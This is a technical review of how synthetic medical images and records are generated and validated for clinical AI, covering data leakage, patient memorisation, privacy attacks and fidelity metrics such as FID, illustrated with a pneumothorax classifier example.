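# Validating generated data used to train and test clinical AI

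## Generated clinical data and the claims made for them

Generated clinical data, also called synthetic data, are medical images, health records and texts produced by a computer model or simulator instead of a clinic. *Synthetic Data in Radiological Imaging* (Sizikova, Badal and colleagues, 2024), a review by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), extends the term to partly artificial examples, such as a real X-ray with a computed tumour added. The generator is the model or simulator that produces the data. The clinical model is the AI system that developers train or test on these data, for instance one that looks for tumours on a scan.

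Developers turn to generated data because real data are scarce where they matter most. Specialists have to label each image, privacy rules limit what hospitals can share, and some patients are underrepresented. Children make up 20% of the US population but account for only 5% of imaging studies, according to Sizikova and colleagues. Generators can produce images in large volumes. The chest X-ray generator RoentGen-v2, introduced in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025), produced 565,154 images in 360 hours of processor time. How useful such images are depends on the generator and the task.

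### How generators work

Most image generators learn from existing images. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one neural network produces images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and training improves both until the generated images resemble the real ones. *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025) used 160 chest X-rays from a GAN called StyleGAN2, with separate models for findings such as fluid around the lung. GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator keeps producing common kinds of image and omits uncommon ones. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* that this removes the rare cases developers most wanted to add.

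Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs. During training, developers add noise to real images step by step until only noise remains, and a network learns to undo each step. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and gradually removes it, usually guided by a text prompt. Moroianu and colleagues trained one such model, RoentGen-v2, on about 68,000 pairs of X-rays and radiology reports. Its prompts give a patient's age, race and sex, followed by the radiologist's summary of the findings.

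General-purpose image generators can produce medical images without the user having to train them on medical data. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used Google's Nano Banana to generate 300 chest X-rays, half of them showing pneumonia. The images carried a digital watermark, and most showed more of the body than a chest X-ray should, so the researchers cropped the lower 30% of every image before using it.

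Physics simulation computes how an image would form instead of imitating existing images. For the breast-imaging dataset *T-SYNTH*, Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva and colleagues (2025) built digital breasts out of fat, glandular tissue, ligaments, ducts and vessels, grew lesions inside half of them, and tracked simulated X-rays through the tissue to a digital copy of a Siemens mammography machine. The 9,000 images have exact labels because the simulation placed every lesion. *Dataset and Benchmark for Enhancing Critical Retained Foreign Object Detection* (2025) describes a similar method for the chest, in which software inserts objects that surgeons may leave behind, such as sponges and wires, into patients' CT scans and computes the resulting X-ray.

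Learned generators are fast, but Sizikova and colleagues warn that they may miss physical constraints and so invent findings or impossible anatomy. A generator that learns only from a fixed set of patients also reproduces that set's gaps. If none of the patients had advanced breast cancer, the generator has no basis for producing it. Simulations follow the physics their builders wrote in, but they need a lot of computing and vary only in the ways the builders allowed. The lesions in T-SYNTH, for example, measure 5, 7 or 9 mm.

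Synthea, a widely used program, writes artificial patient histories from rules about how diseases arise and how clinicians treat them. MedGAN instead learned from real records and produces lists of diagnosis codes. Ibrahim, Al Khalil and colleagues (2024) explain in *Generative AI for Synthetic Data Across Multiple Medical Modalities*, a review of 249 papers, that records pose a technical problem that images do not. GANs and most diffusion models work with continuous quantities such as pixel brightness, whereas a diagnosis code is either present or absent. A common remedy is to compress the records into continuous numbers, generate new numbers, and convert them back.

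Large language models can write clinical notes and case reports, and play the patient in a conversation. The text they produce is so fluent that its errors are hard to notice. Tian and colleagues describe a note that combines incompatible drugs and another in which the timing of the examinations makes no sense.

Finally, a generator can edit a real image. RoentMod (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) takes a patient's X-ray and a prompt such as "right upper lobe mass", then adds the mass and leaves the rest of the anatomy largely unchanged.

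### Measuring a clinical model

The example from here on is a classifier that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lung, or pneumothorax. In this condition, air gets between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung shrinks away from the ribs. The X-ray shows a thin line at the lung's edge and only black beyond it. The line can be faint, emergency doctors often miss it, and a missed case can quickly become life-threatening. The classifier gives each X-ray a score between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

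AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the classifier flags. *Evaluating AI Models for Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* tested two AI models on 2,000 X-rays, half of which showed a collapsed lung. One model had a sensitivity of 57%, so it missed about 430 of the 1,000 cases. The other had a sensitivity of 88% and missed about 120, but nearly half of the X-rays it flagged showed no collapsed lung.

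Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will have the disease. AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Halving every predicted risk makes each patient appear half as likely to be ill but leaves the ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged. For models that outline an organ or lesion, researchers use the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas. If the model and a radiologist each mark 100 pixels, 80 of them in common, the Dice score is 0.8.

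Developers can also test generated data by training a clinical model on it alone and scoring the model on data from real patients, a method called "train on synthetic, test on real" (TSTR). Datir, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Real and ChatGPT-Generated Radiographs for Training Deep Learning Models*, had ChatGPT produce 1,526 X-rays of knees with and without osteoarthritis, and trained a classifier on them. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.563 on 1,656 real X-rays, little better than chance. The same kind of classifier reached 0.758 after training on 1,526 real images.

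### The claim behind each use

The most modest claim made for generated data is that adding it to real training data makes a clinical model perform better on real patients. The images don't have to look realistic to do this. Often the improvement is small. When Datir and colleagues trained on real and generated knee images together, the AUROC rose from 0.758 to 0.782, but the confidence intervals overlapped and the training set was twice as large. One reason may be that realistic images don't necessarily add anything new. *Clinically Aware Synthetic Image Generation for Concept Coverage in Chest X-ray Models* (2026) cautions that generated images can add visual variety without adding new combinations of clinical findings.

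Replacing real training data is more ambitious, since the generated set must then contain everything the task requires. ChatGPT's knee images plainly did not meet this requirement, while Nano Banana's chest X-rays came much closer. On one large real dataset, Peng and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.877 for a pneumonia classifier trained only on generated X-rays, against 0.908 for one trained on the same number of real ones. The difference was not statistically significant, although the study was not designed to show that the two are equivalent. Whether generated data can replace real data therefore depends on the generator and the task.

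Hospitals may also want to share generated data instead of patients' records. This means claiming that outside researchers will get the same answers from the generated data as from the original, and that nobody can recover a patient's information from it. It is hard to meet both claims, because a generator that copies patients' records closely will do well on the first and badly on the second.

Estimating a clinical model's performance is the most demanding use of generated data, because the estimate is itself the end result. Suppose the collapsed-lung classifier finds 95% of large collapses and 60% of small ones, and that the two are equally common among real patients. Its true sensitivity is 77.5%. If the generator makes nine large collapses for every small one, the measured sensitivity is 91.5%, even though every image may be flawless. The same imbalance in a training set would do less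 damage, since a later test on real patients would expose a weak classifier. A generated test set has no such later check, so Sizikova and colleagues require more of test data than of training data.

Comparisons are somewhat easier than absolute estimates, because only the order of the results has to hold in patients. The simulation software underlying T-SYNTH earned its reputation through such a comparison. According to *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset* (2023), an earlier virtual trial used the software to compare two kinds of breast imaging and replicated the result of a clinical study with hundreds of women.

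Developers can also use generated cases to search for failures. This use requires them to claim only that the model fails on a particular case and that such a case could occur in a patient. The set does not need to match the proportions found in real patients, and deliberately over-representing some cases can help. For example, *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) describes test groups with chosen demographics and diseases, built to reveal bias. However, the failure rate in such a set is not an estimate of the failure rate in a hospital.

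Baschet, Marque and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research*, think that much of the confusion in the field comes from mixing up two roles of generated data: substituting for real data and simulating what nobody has observed. Evidence that data serve one role well is little evidence that they serve the other. Data that match a hospital's averages may be useless for a rare subgroup, and a simulator built to produce unusual cases may depart from the averages on purpose.

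### Six layers between the data and the patient

"Realistic" can mean several things, even within a single use. Tian and colleagues distinguish six layers between generated data and patient benefit: statistical fidelity, biological plausibility, clinical validity, downstream utility, external validity and clinical decision utility. They argue that developers need evidence at each layer, and that the usual claim that generated data "approach" real data is only about statistical fidelity.

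Statistical fidelity means that the generated set as a whole resembles the real set. A generator's X-rays of collapsed lungs could match those in a hospital's archive in brightness, texture and general anatomy, and radiologists might well accept them. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed four radiologists a mix of real X-rays and images from two commercial generators. The radiologists recognised only 45% of the generated images. They caught collapsed lungs most often, at 55%. They already had the finding in writing, however, and judged only whether each image was real. The generated images can therefore pass for real X-rays, but the study did not test whether they show the disease correctly.

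Biological plausibility has to be judged in each individual case. A generated X-ray with perfect texture might show blood vessels continuing past the edge of a collapsed lung, where there is only air. This error covers a small part of one image and would hardly change a statistic computed over thousands. Peng and colleagues found the same kind of contradiction in generated ultrasound scans of the neck arteries, where the visible narrowing of the artery did not always match the blood flow shown beside it.

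Suppose every image is anatomically correct, but nearly every collapsed lung has a chest drain in it, the tube doctors use to let the air out. Each image could belong to a real patient, but nearly all the patients with collapsed lungs would already have been diagnosed and treated, whereas the classifier is meant to find undiagnosed patients. The set therefore lacks clinical validity, meaning faithfulness to the disease as it occurs. Real archives have this flaw too, and generators can learn such associations. When Cooke and colleagues prompted RoentMod for findings other than an enlarged heart, an enlarged heart still appeared in at least 35% of the images for each finding.

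A classifier trained on those X-rays could still do well on downstream utility, meaning performance on real patients, if many of the test patients also have drains. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) cites a collapsed-lung classifier, trained on real images, with an AUROC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without. The gap was smaller in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), where classifiers built on a newer model scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. Still, an overall score can hide weak performance on patients without drains, who are the ones who need the alarm.

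The layers also do not have to be satisfied in order, because realism is neither necessary for utility nor a guarantee of it. Peng and colleagues trained a useful pneumonia classifier on chest X-rays generated by Nano Banana, even though a clinician could tell the images from real ones with 76% accuracy.

External validity is the extent to which performance holds up in a different hospital, on a different scanner or in a different population. For collapsed lung, *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* cites a fall in AUROC from 0.87 to 0.74 when a classifier was tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. When a model trained on generated data shows such a drop, the generated data may not be the cause. The retinal-detachment classifier that Peng and colleagues trained on generated eye photographs fell from 0.963 on one real dataset to 0.663 on another, but a comparison model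 trained on real photographs fell slightly further, from 0.937 to 0.628.

Clinical decision utility is a model's effect on what doctors do and how patients fare. A classifier that works in every hospital may change nothing if doctors ignore it or would have found the same cases anyway. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) studied emergency physicians in an online simulation and found that AI alerts redirected the use of chest CT scans without reducing it. The simulation did not measure outcomes in real patients. *Clinical and Economic Evaluation* (Tsai, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned trial that would test utility more directly by randomising groups instead of individual patients in emergency and critical care to assess an AI system for collapsed lungs and misplaced tubes.

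## Keeping test patients out of the generator and checking for copied patients

Evidence at any of these layers depends on a comparison with real patients, and the comparison is fair only if neither the generator nor the clinical model has learned from those patients. Developers therefore have to divide the real data by patient before they train the generator. One patient may have several X-rays, and a CT scan consists of hundreds of cross-sections. If developers split the images at random, many patients end up in both the training and test data.

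In *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling*, Thalhammer, Ogórek and colleagues (2026) studied chest CT scans, some of which showed a blood clot in the lung's arteries. They trained a generator on 934 patients to turn a compact numerical description of a slice back into an image. They then computed such descriptions for another 871 patients, drew new descriptions from the same range, and used the generator to turn the new ones into images. They kept a further 88 patients for validation and 91 for the final test. On those 91, a classifier trained only on generated slices reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.872 for one trained on real slices. Copies of test patients cannot explain the good result, because no test patient was used in any earlier stage.

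Data lineage is a record of which patients' data reached the generator, the clinical model and the final test. It has to include indirect routes. For example, the generator was never trained on data from the 871 patients, but every generated image derives from their scans.

Developers who split the data several times, as in cross-validation, have to generate new data for each split. *Leakage-Controlled Structure-Preserving Augmentation and Template-Aware Evaluation for Bangla Symptom-Based Disease Prediction* (2026) recommends generating it only from that split's training portion. Deleting exact duplicates afterwards is not enough, because two patients' symptom lists may differ in only one or two entries.

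### Leakage through the generator

Leakage means that information about test cases reaches the generator or the clinical model during training. Suppose a hospital trains a generator on its whole archive, trains a collapsed-lung classifier only on the generated X-rays, and tests it on 1,000 patients from the archive who have collapsed lungs. If the generator reproduced X-rays from 200 of those patients, the classifier has in effect trained on them. If it then flags all 200 and 80% of the other 800, its measured sensitivity is 84%, but its true sensitivity is 80%.

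*Improving COVID-19 CXR Detection with Synthetic Data Augmentation* (2021) reports better results on a local hospital's X-rays after adding generated images, but says leakage may be one reason, since the generated images were based on the test data. In partial defence, it says that a GAN's generator never receives real images, only feedback from the network trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. This offers little protection, because the feedback depends on the real images. *Synthetically Enhanced* (2023) also warns of inflated results when the test set is not separate from the generator's source data.

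Generating the training and test sets from the same patients creates a similar problem. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) suggests training separate generators on separate groups of patients, though each generator then has less data to learn from and may turn out worse. The paper trained every generator on all the data and found no sign of inflated scores, so the overlap may not always bias results.

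With a general-purpose generator, developers usually cannot complete the record because they don't know which images the company trained it on. Those images may include public medical benchmarks, which are easy to download. In the Nano Banana study, performance was lower on a private cohort than on a public one. Earlier exposure to the public images could explain the difference, but so could ordinary differences between hospitals. The final test is safer with images that never left the hospital or that the hospital took after the generator's release.

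### Memorisation

A generator has memorised a patient if it reproduces that patient's image, even if the copy is slightly rotated, flipped or changed in contrast. Diffusion models are prone to this because they are trained to restore images to which developers have added noise, as Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*. A large enough network can do this by memorising those images instead of learning about the population they came from.

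*Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues, 2024) measured how often diffusion models copy their training images. The researchers trained models on coronary CT, knee MRI, brain MRI and X-rays, with training sets of 242 to 10,000 images, and had each model generate as many images as it had trained on. They then searched for copies using a second network, which gives nearly the same description to an image and its rotated or flipped version. To decide how similar two images had to be to count as a copy, they paired each training image with the most similar image in a separate validation set and set the threshold so that only 5% of these pairs would count.

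On average, the models had memorised 37.2% of the training data, and 68.7% of the generated images were copies. For X-rays the figures were 32.6% and 54.5%. Some of these are false alarms. With 10,000 generated X-rays, the method also flagged as memorised 5.9% of images that the model had never trained on. Two experts each graded 50 of the detected X-ray copies and rejected six. They judged most of the others to be copies with small differences, such as missing vessels or foreign objects. Such a copy might still identify the patient but lack the faint line that shows a collapsed lung.

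The memorisation rate depends heavily on training. When Dar and colleagues randomly flipped and rotated the X-rays during training, the memorised share fell from 32.6% to 5.6%, about the false-alarm rate. For coronary CT, with only 242 training volumes, flipping and rotating reduced the share of copies among one model's images only from 83.1% to 76.3%. Longer training increased memorisation. More data reduced the memorised share but not the number of patients affected. The model memorised about 2,700 of 5,000 training X-rays, and about 3,500 when trained on 20,000. A GAN trained on X-rays produced almost no copies, but radiologists preferred the diffusion model's images.

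More recent results show that copying can be avoided, at least in forms that current methods detect. Thalhammer and colleagues rejected any new description that was too close to a real one, and found no direct copies among 38,000 generated slices. They do not present this filter as a formal guarantee.

Rare patients are probably at greatest risk of being copied. Scardace and colleagues cite evidence that generators memorise under-represented groups more readily than common ones. In *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI*, the generated tumours were closer to the training data than the generated healthy anatomy was. A copied rare case also adds nothing to a training set that already contains the original.

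Measures of fidelity don't detect copied patients, and their scores may improve when copies are present. The most common measure for images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares real and generated images in the feature space of a neural network. A lower FID means the generated images are closer to the real ones. In *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2026) replaced between 5% and 45% of a set of MRI slices with copies of training slices. FID fell as the share of copies rose, which a developer would normally read as an improvement.

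### Nearest-neighbour comparison

The simplest check for copying uses a held-out set of real patients from the same source as the training patients. For each generated image, developers find the nearest training image and the nearest held-out image. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) describes the resulting statistic, the share of generated records that are nearer to a training record than to a held-out one. If the two sets are the same size and the generator has learned only general patterns, the share should be about 50%.

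Suppose 700 of 1,000 generated X-rays lie nearer to a training image than to a held-out one. If the expected share is 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. The observed share is 20 points too high, which is more than 12 standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The generator may have copied 400 images, with the other 600 dividing evenly (400 + 300 = 700). Or it may have copied none, but made many images slightly closer to the training patients. Developers have to inspect the closest pairs to find out.

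The 50% also assumes that the training and held-out sets are the same size and have no patients in common. With four times as many training images as held-out images, the expected share without copying is 80%. If the held-out set contains other images of the training patients, a copy may lie close to both sets, which moves the share back towards 50% despite the copying.

A few copies are easy to miss. Ten exact copies among 1,000 images raise the share only to 50.5%, well within the standard error, but releasing the set would still expose ten patients. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) applied distance tests of the kind used in industry to more than 10,000 datasets, generated from census and bank records in nine set-ups. In seven set-ups every dataset passed, yet a stronger attack could detect whether certain unusual records had been in the training data, with an AUROC above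 0.8 for some of them.

How well a check finds copies also depends on the distance measure it uses. A pixel-by-pixel comparison can miss a slightly rotated copy, and Scardace and colleagues note that networks trained on everyday photographs overlook fine anatomical similarities. Deo and colleagues built a detector on MRI features that found exact copies perfectly, but its average AUROC dropped to 0.76 for copies rotated by five degrees. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Consistency* (2025) found that a filter for generated chest X-rays also performed substantially worse on near-duplicates. Copy detectors are also not designed to recognise a person. *LCMem* (2025) notes that a different image of the same patient does not count as a copy, although it may still reveal who the patient is.

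### The authenticity score

*How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) proposed a check that needs no held-out set. The check finds the training case nearest to each generated case. If the generated case is closer to that training case than any other training case is, it counts as a copy. For example, a generated X-ray fails if it is at a distance of 2 from its nearest training X-ray, and that X-ray is at a distance of 5 from its own nearest neighbour in the training data. The authenticity score is the share of generated cases that pass.

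Alaa and colleagues applied the score to a competition in which 16 entries generated intensive-care records. The organisers had ranked the entries by how well predictive models trained on them performed. The winner had simply added random noise to the real records. The resulting data did well on measures of realism and variety, but its authenticity score was among the lowest.

The score measures closeness relative to the distances between training cases, so it can both flag new cases as copies and miss real copies. An unusual patient has no close neighbours, so a new case that is only loosely similar may count as a copy. Adjacent CT slices from one patient are nearly identical, so a copy with a little added noise may be farther from the original than the next slice is, and so go undetected. Deo and colleagues also found that the score changed markedly when they altered the copied images slightly.

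### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a given patient was in the generator's training data. *Overview of the ImageCLEFmedical 2026 GANs task* (Andrei, Constantin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version in which the attacker scores each real image, from both training and held-out patients, by its closeness to the nearest generated image. The AUROC of these scores measures how well the attacker can tell the two groups apart.

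In stronger attacks, the attacker trains many generators, half with the target patient's record and half without, to learn how the record changes the output. This can reveal a record's influence even when the generator hasn't copied it, but it takes a lot of computation. Yao and colleagues used 1,000 such generators in attacks that they had to develop separately for each record. *ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026) proposes a test that takes less computation because it needs only two. The tester trains the generator on two different sets of records, trains a classifier to tell the two generated datasets apart, and checks whether the classifier can also tell which training set a real record came from. The results were comparable to those of stronger attacks, but the tests did not use clinical data, and the researchers work for Aindo, which develops its own generator.

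A successful attack shows that information has leaked, but an attack may fail only because it was weak. Andrei and colleagues ran a competition in which teams received 10,000 lung CT slices generated by a GAN and had to decide which of 2,140 real slices were in its training data. No listed entry beat chance. One team had not used the generated images, so its failure isn't evidence that the GAN is safe. A year earlier, when the task was to identify which subset of data had been used to train a diffusion model, several teams exceeded 98% accuracy.

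Combining the scores from several attacks into one can also hide a serious leak. Andrei and colleagues average the scores from four attacks, so a generator that fails one completely and fully resists the other three still scores 0.75 out of 1.

Baschet and colleagues want every cardiology study that uses generated data to report membership inference as part of a minimum set of results. But in *Synthetic Cardiac MRI Image Generation using Deep Generative Models*, Kumarasinghe, Devindio and colleagues (2026) find that earlier work often omits privacy tests or treats them superficially. *Balancing Fidelity, Utility, and Privacy in Synthetic Cardiac MRI Generation* (2026) is an exception that includes both nearest-neighbour analysis and membership inference.

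### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits copying during training. Developers typically cap each record's influence on every training step and add random noise. Adding or removing one record can then change the probability of any outcome of training by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure in the usual version. A smaller ε therefore gives a stronger guarantee. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. The latter is a weak formal guarantee, though values up to 10 are common in image generation.

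*From Easy to Hard++* (2026) measured the effect of the added noise at ε = 10 on four image datasets. FID rose from 1.1 to 2.5, 5.7 to 11.6, 7.0 to 20.0 and 6.6 to 20.3. Classifiers trained on the generated images were affected much less, losing between 0.1 and 2.9 percentage points of accuracy. Medical images may fare worse. *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026) reports that differentially private fine-tuning typically degrades image quality severely, and *LCMem* calls the method impractical at high resolution.

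In *FedDP-PALD* (2026), which generated medical images, differential privacy reduced the AUROC of a privacy attack from about 0.62 to about 0.51, close to chance.

However, the differential privacy guarantee covers only the unit that developers choose. If they limit the influence of each slice rather than each patient, a patient who contributes 200 slices has much weaker protection than the stated ε suggests. The guarantee also covers only the steps where developers apply it. Thalhammer and colleagues point out that training their generator with differential privacy would not have protected the patients whose descriptions they used to make the new images.

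## Measuring how close generated images are to real ones

After separating the patients and checking for copies, developers usually measure how closely the generated images, as a group, resemble real ones. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez, 2026) reviewed 160 studies of generated medical images. Of these, 101 reported an automated measure of image quality and only 50 included evidence from human readers. Automated measures take little effort and give a single number, but a set of images with a better score isn't always more useful.

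### The Fréchet Inception Distance

FID starts with Inception-v3, a neural network trained to sort everyday photographs into categories from ImageNet, a large image collection. Developers run each image through the network but stop just before the last layer, which picks a category. The output at that point is a list of 2,048 numbers, called features, that summarise the shapes and textures in the image.

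Developers then average each feature over all the real images, which gives the mean μᵣ. They also calculate the covariance matrix Σᵣ, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. The same calculation for the generated images gives μ₉ and Σ₉. FID is the squared distance between two normal (bell-shaped) distributions with these means and covariances:

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½)

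The part before the plus sign is the squared distance between the two averages. The rest compares how the features vary. The trace, tr, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With one feature, the formula becomes (μᵣ − μ₉)² + (σᵣ − σ₉)², where σ is the standard deviation. Identical sets score 0, and the score has no upper limit.

Only the means and covariances affect the score. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* that the formula is also exact for a wider family of symmetrical distributions, so FID isn't unreliable just because the features aren't perfectly normal. But medical data often contain a large healthy group and a small sick one, and a mean and a covariance describe such a mixture poorly.

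### How a generator can lose a disease and score better

Suppose the network reduces each X-ray to a single number. This number follows N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, in the 95% of patients without a rare disease, and N(4,1) in the 5% with it. The mean over all patients is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. The variance is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 4² = 1.76, so the standard deviation is 1.33.

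One generator reproduces the healthy patients perfectly but never produces the disease. Its images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so their squared distance from the real data is 0.2² + 0.33² = 0.15. Another generator produces both groups in the right proportions but adds 0.5 to every image, perhaps because its X-rays are all slightly too bright, though just as easy to diagnose. Its mean is 0.7 and its standard deviation is still 1.33, so its squared distance is 0.5² = 0.25. FID therefore gives a better score to the generator that omits the disease, even though a classifier trained on its images would have no examples of the disease to learn from.

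The rarer the disease, the less the score rises when a generator leaves it out. If only 1% of patients have the disease, omitting it adds 0.007 to the score, while a harmless shift of 0.09 adds more. A generator could also get a perfect score of 0 by drawing all its images from one normal distribution with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1.33, although the real data contain two separate groups.

### Kernel distances

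Kernel distances compare the average similarity within and between the sets of real and generated images, without assuming that the image features follow a particular distribution. A kernel is a function that takes the features of two images and returns their similarity, such as a value near 1 for almost identical images and near 0 for very different ones. The resulting distance is called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square is the average similarity between two real images plus the average between two generated images, minus twice the average between a real image and a generated one. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the distance is 0.

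The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) applies this method to Inception features, and CMMD applies it to features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. With a suitable kernel, the single normal distribution in the example no longer gets a perfect score.

Kernel distances also favour the wrong generator in this example, even more strongly than FID does. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the squared distance is about 0.003 for the generator that dropped the disease and 0.041 for the one that shifted every image. The formula squares the missing patients' 5% share, giving 0.0025, whereas the shift affects all patients.

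Tam and Engelhardt (2025) propose another alternative, the Embedded Characteristic Score, in *Assessing the Distributional Fidelity of Synthetic Chest X-rays*. The score uses characteristic functions, which, unlike a mean and a covariance, determine a distribution completely.

### Precision and recall for generators

A single measure of distance between generated and real images cannot show whether the generated images are unrealistic or lack variety. Precision and recall measure these two problems separately. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones.

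To define the range of the real images, developers usually draw a sphere around each one in feature space, just large enough to reach a nearby real image, such as the third nearest. A generated image counts towards precision if it lies inside at least one sphere. For recall, developers draw the spheres around the generated images and count the real images inside them.

With 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images, both generators in the example have a precision close to 100%. The one that shifted every image also has a recall close to 100%, while the one that lost the disease has a recall of about 97%. Recall now ranks the generators correctly, but a difference of three percentage points is easy to overlook. The problem is clearer when developers calculate recall for the sick patients alone, which gives roughly 50%. Even this is too high, since the generator made no images of sick patients.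 Its most extreme healthy images have few neighbours, so their spheres are large and cover part of the sick group.

Recall also does not measure proportions. If the generator produced the disease in 0.5% of images instead of 5%, those few images could still have spheres large enough to cover all the real images of the disease. Both precision and recall also depend on the network that supplies the features. If that network does not respond to the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung, a generated set without the line can have perfect precision and recall.

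In *Topological alternatives for Precision and Recall in generative models*, Dmitriev, Trofimov and colleagues (2025) avoid this dependence by working directly with pixels. Their measure links images that are closer together than a threshold, and tracks the clusters and gaps that result as the threshold grows. They tested it on ten families of generators, using everyday pictures, handwritten digits, audio and artificial data, but no medical images.

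### Real-to-real distance as a baseline

None of these distances has a scale that shows which values are good. *Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts* (2025) describes two sets of generated mammograms with FIDs of 22 and 43. Both are within the range of 10 to 50 reported in earlier studies of generated medical images, and the paper cites them as a sign of reasonable visual quality. But some images contained artifacts, and neither set matched the distribution of breast area in real patients.

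Developers can interpret the FID between generated and real images by comparing it with the FID between two groups of real patients. Suppose a hospital's generated X-rays have an FID of 20 compared with its real ones. If two random groups of the hospital's own patients have an FID of 18, the generated images differ from the real ones little more than real patients differ from each other. An FID of 2 between those groups would instead mean that the generator has introduced a clear difference. The FID between the hospital's real X-rays and another hospital's is a useful second reference because it shows how the generator's errors compare with an ordinary change of scanner and population.

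Woodland, Castelo and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, divided the distance between each generator's images and the real ones by the distance between two random halves of the real data. With Inception features, their best chest X-ray generator had a ratio of 7.7. For liver CT the best ratio was 0.78. A ratio below 1 may be due to chance or to copied patients, so it doesn't mean that the generated images are better than real ones. The liver dataset contained only 20 CT studies.

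The baseline needs the same number of images as the comparison, because small samples tend to make FID too high. With 2,048 features, the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, which small samples estimate badly. The baseline images also need to be split by patient, because slices of the same CT scan in both halves would make the baseline too low.

Even a ratio applies only to the feature network used to compute it. For the same generated chest X-rays, the ratio was 7.7 with Inception-v3 but 25 and 441 when Woodland and colleagues used two other networks.

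### Do the scores agree with radiologists?

Inception-v3 was trained without medical images, so several research groups have replaced it with a network trained on scans. Woodland and colleagues tested whether this helps. They trained 16 GANs, four each on chest X-rays, liver CT, brain MRI and heart MRI. For each GAN, five medical specialists looked at ten real and ten generated images, guessed which were real and rated how realistic they looked. The researchers then calculated Fréchet distances with 11 networks, seven trained on everyday photographs and four on RadImageNet, a collection of 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound exams.

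The networks trained on photographs did better. For chest X-rays, all seven ranked the four GANs in the same order as three radiologists who had compared the GANs separately. The RadImageNet version of Inception-v3 instead gave the best score to a GAN that had produced several X-rays with obviously distorted anatomy. RadImageNet contains no X-rays, which might explain this, but its networks also did poorly on liver CT, even though RadImageNet includes about 300,000 CT scans. They ranked the GAN that specialists considered best as one of the worst. Woodland and colleagues suggest that networks trained to detect disease may focus on small regions and so assess whole images badly.

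The agreement with human judgement was weaker than the paper's summary implies. Across all 16 GANs, the best network's distances correlated at 0.475 with the specialists' ratings. The paper calls this significant, but the p-value was 0.064, above its threshold of 0.05. The human judgements were also not fully consistent. Specialists mistook 48% of the images from the radiologists' favourite chest X-ray GAN for real, and the same share from the GAN that the radiologists ranked third.

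Konz, Osuala and colleagues (2024), in *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)*, describe each image by 464 radiomic features instead of features from a neural network. Radiomic features are standard measurements of brightness and texture, some taken after filters separate fine detail from coarse. They then calculate the Fréchet distance between the features of the real and generated images and take its logarithm. Because radiomic features have fixed definitions, developers can see which ones differ between real and generated images, which is hard to do with neural network features.

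Konz and colleagues compared FRD with realism ratings of 90 generated mammograms by two breast radiologists and a surgical oncologist. A good measure should give lower distances to images that readers find more realistic. FRD did so, with a correlation of about −0.65, while FID and its RadImageNet version, RadFID, correlated positively with the ratings. However, each correlation was calculated from only six averages, one for each combination of dataset and viewing angle. With so few points, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong as FRD's about one time in six.

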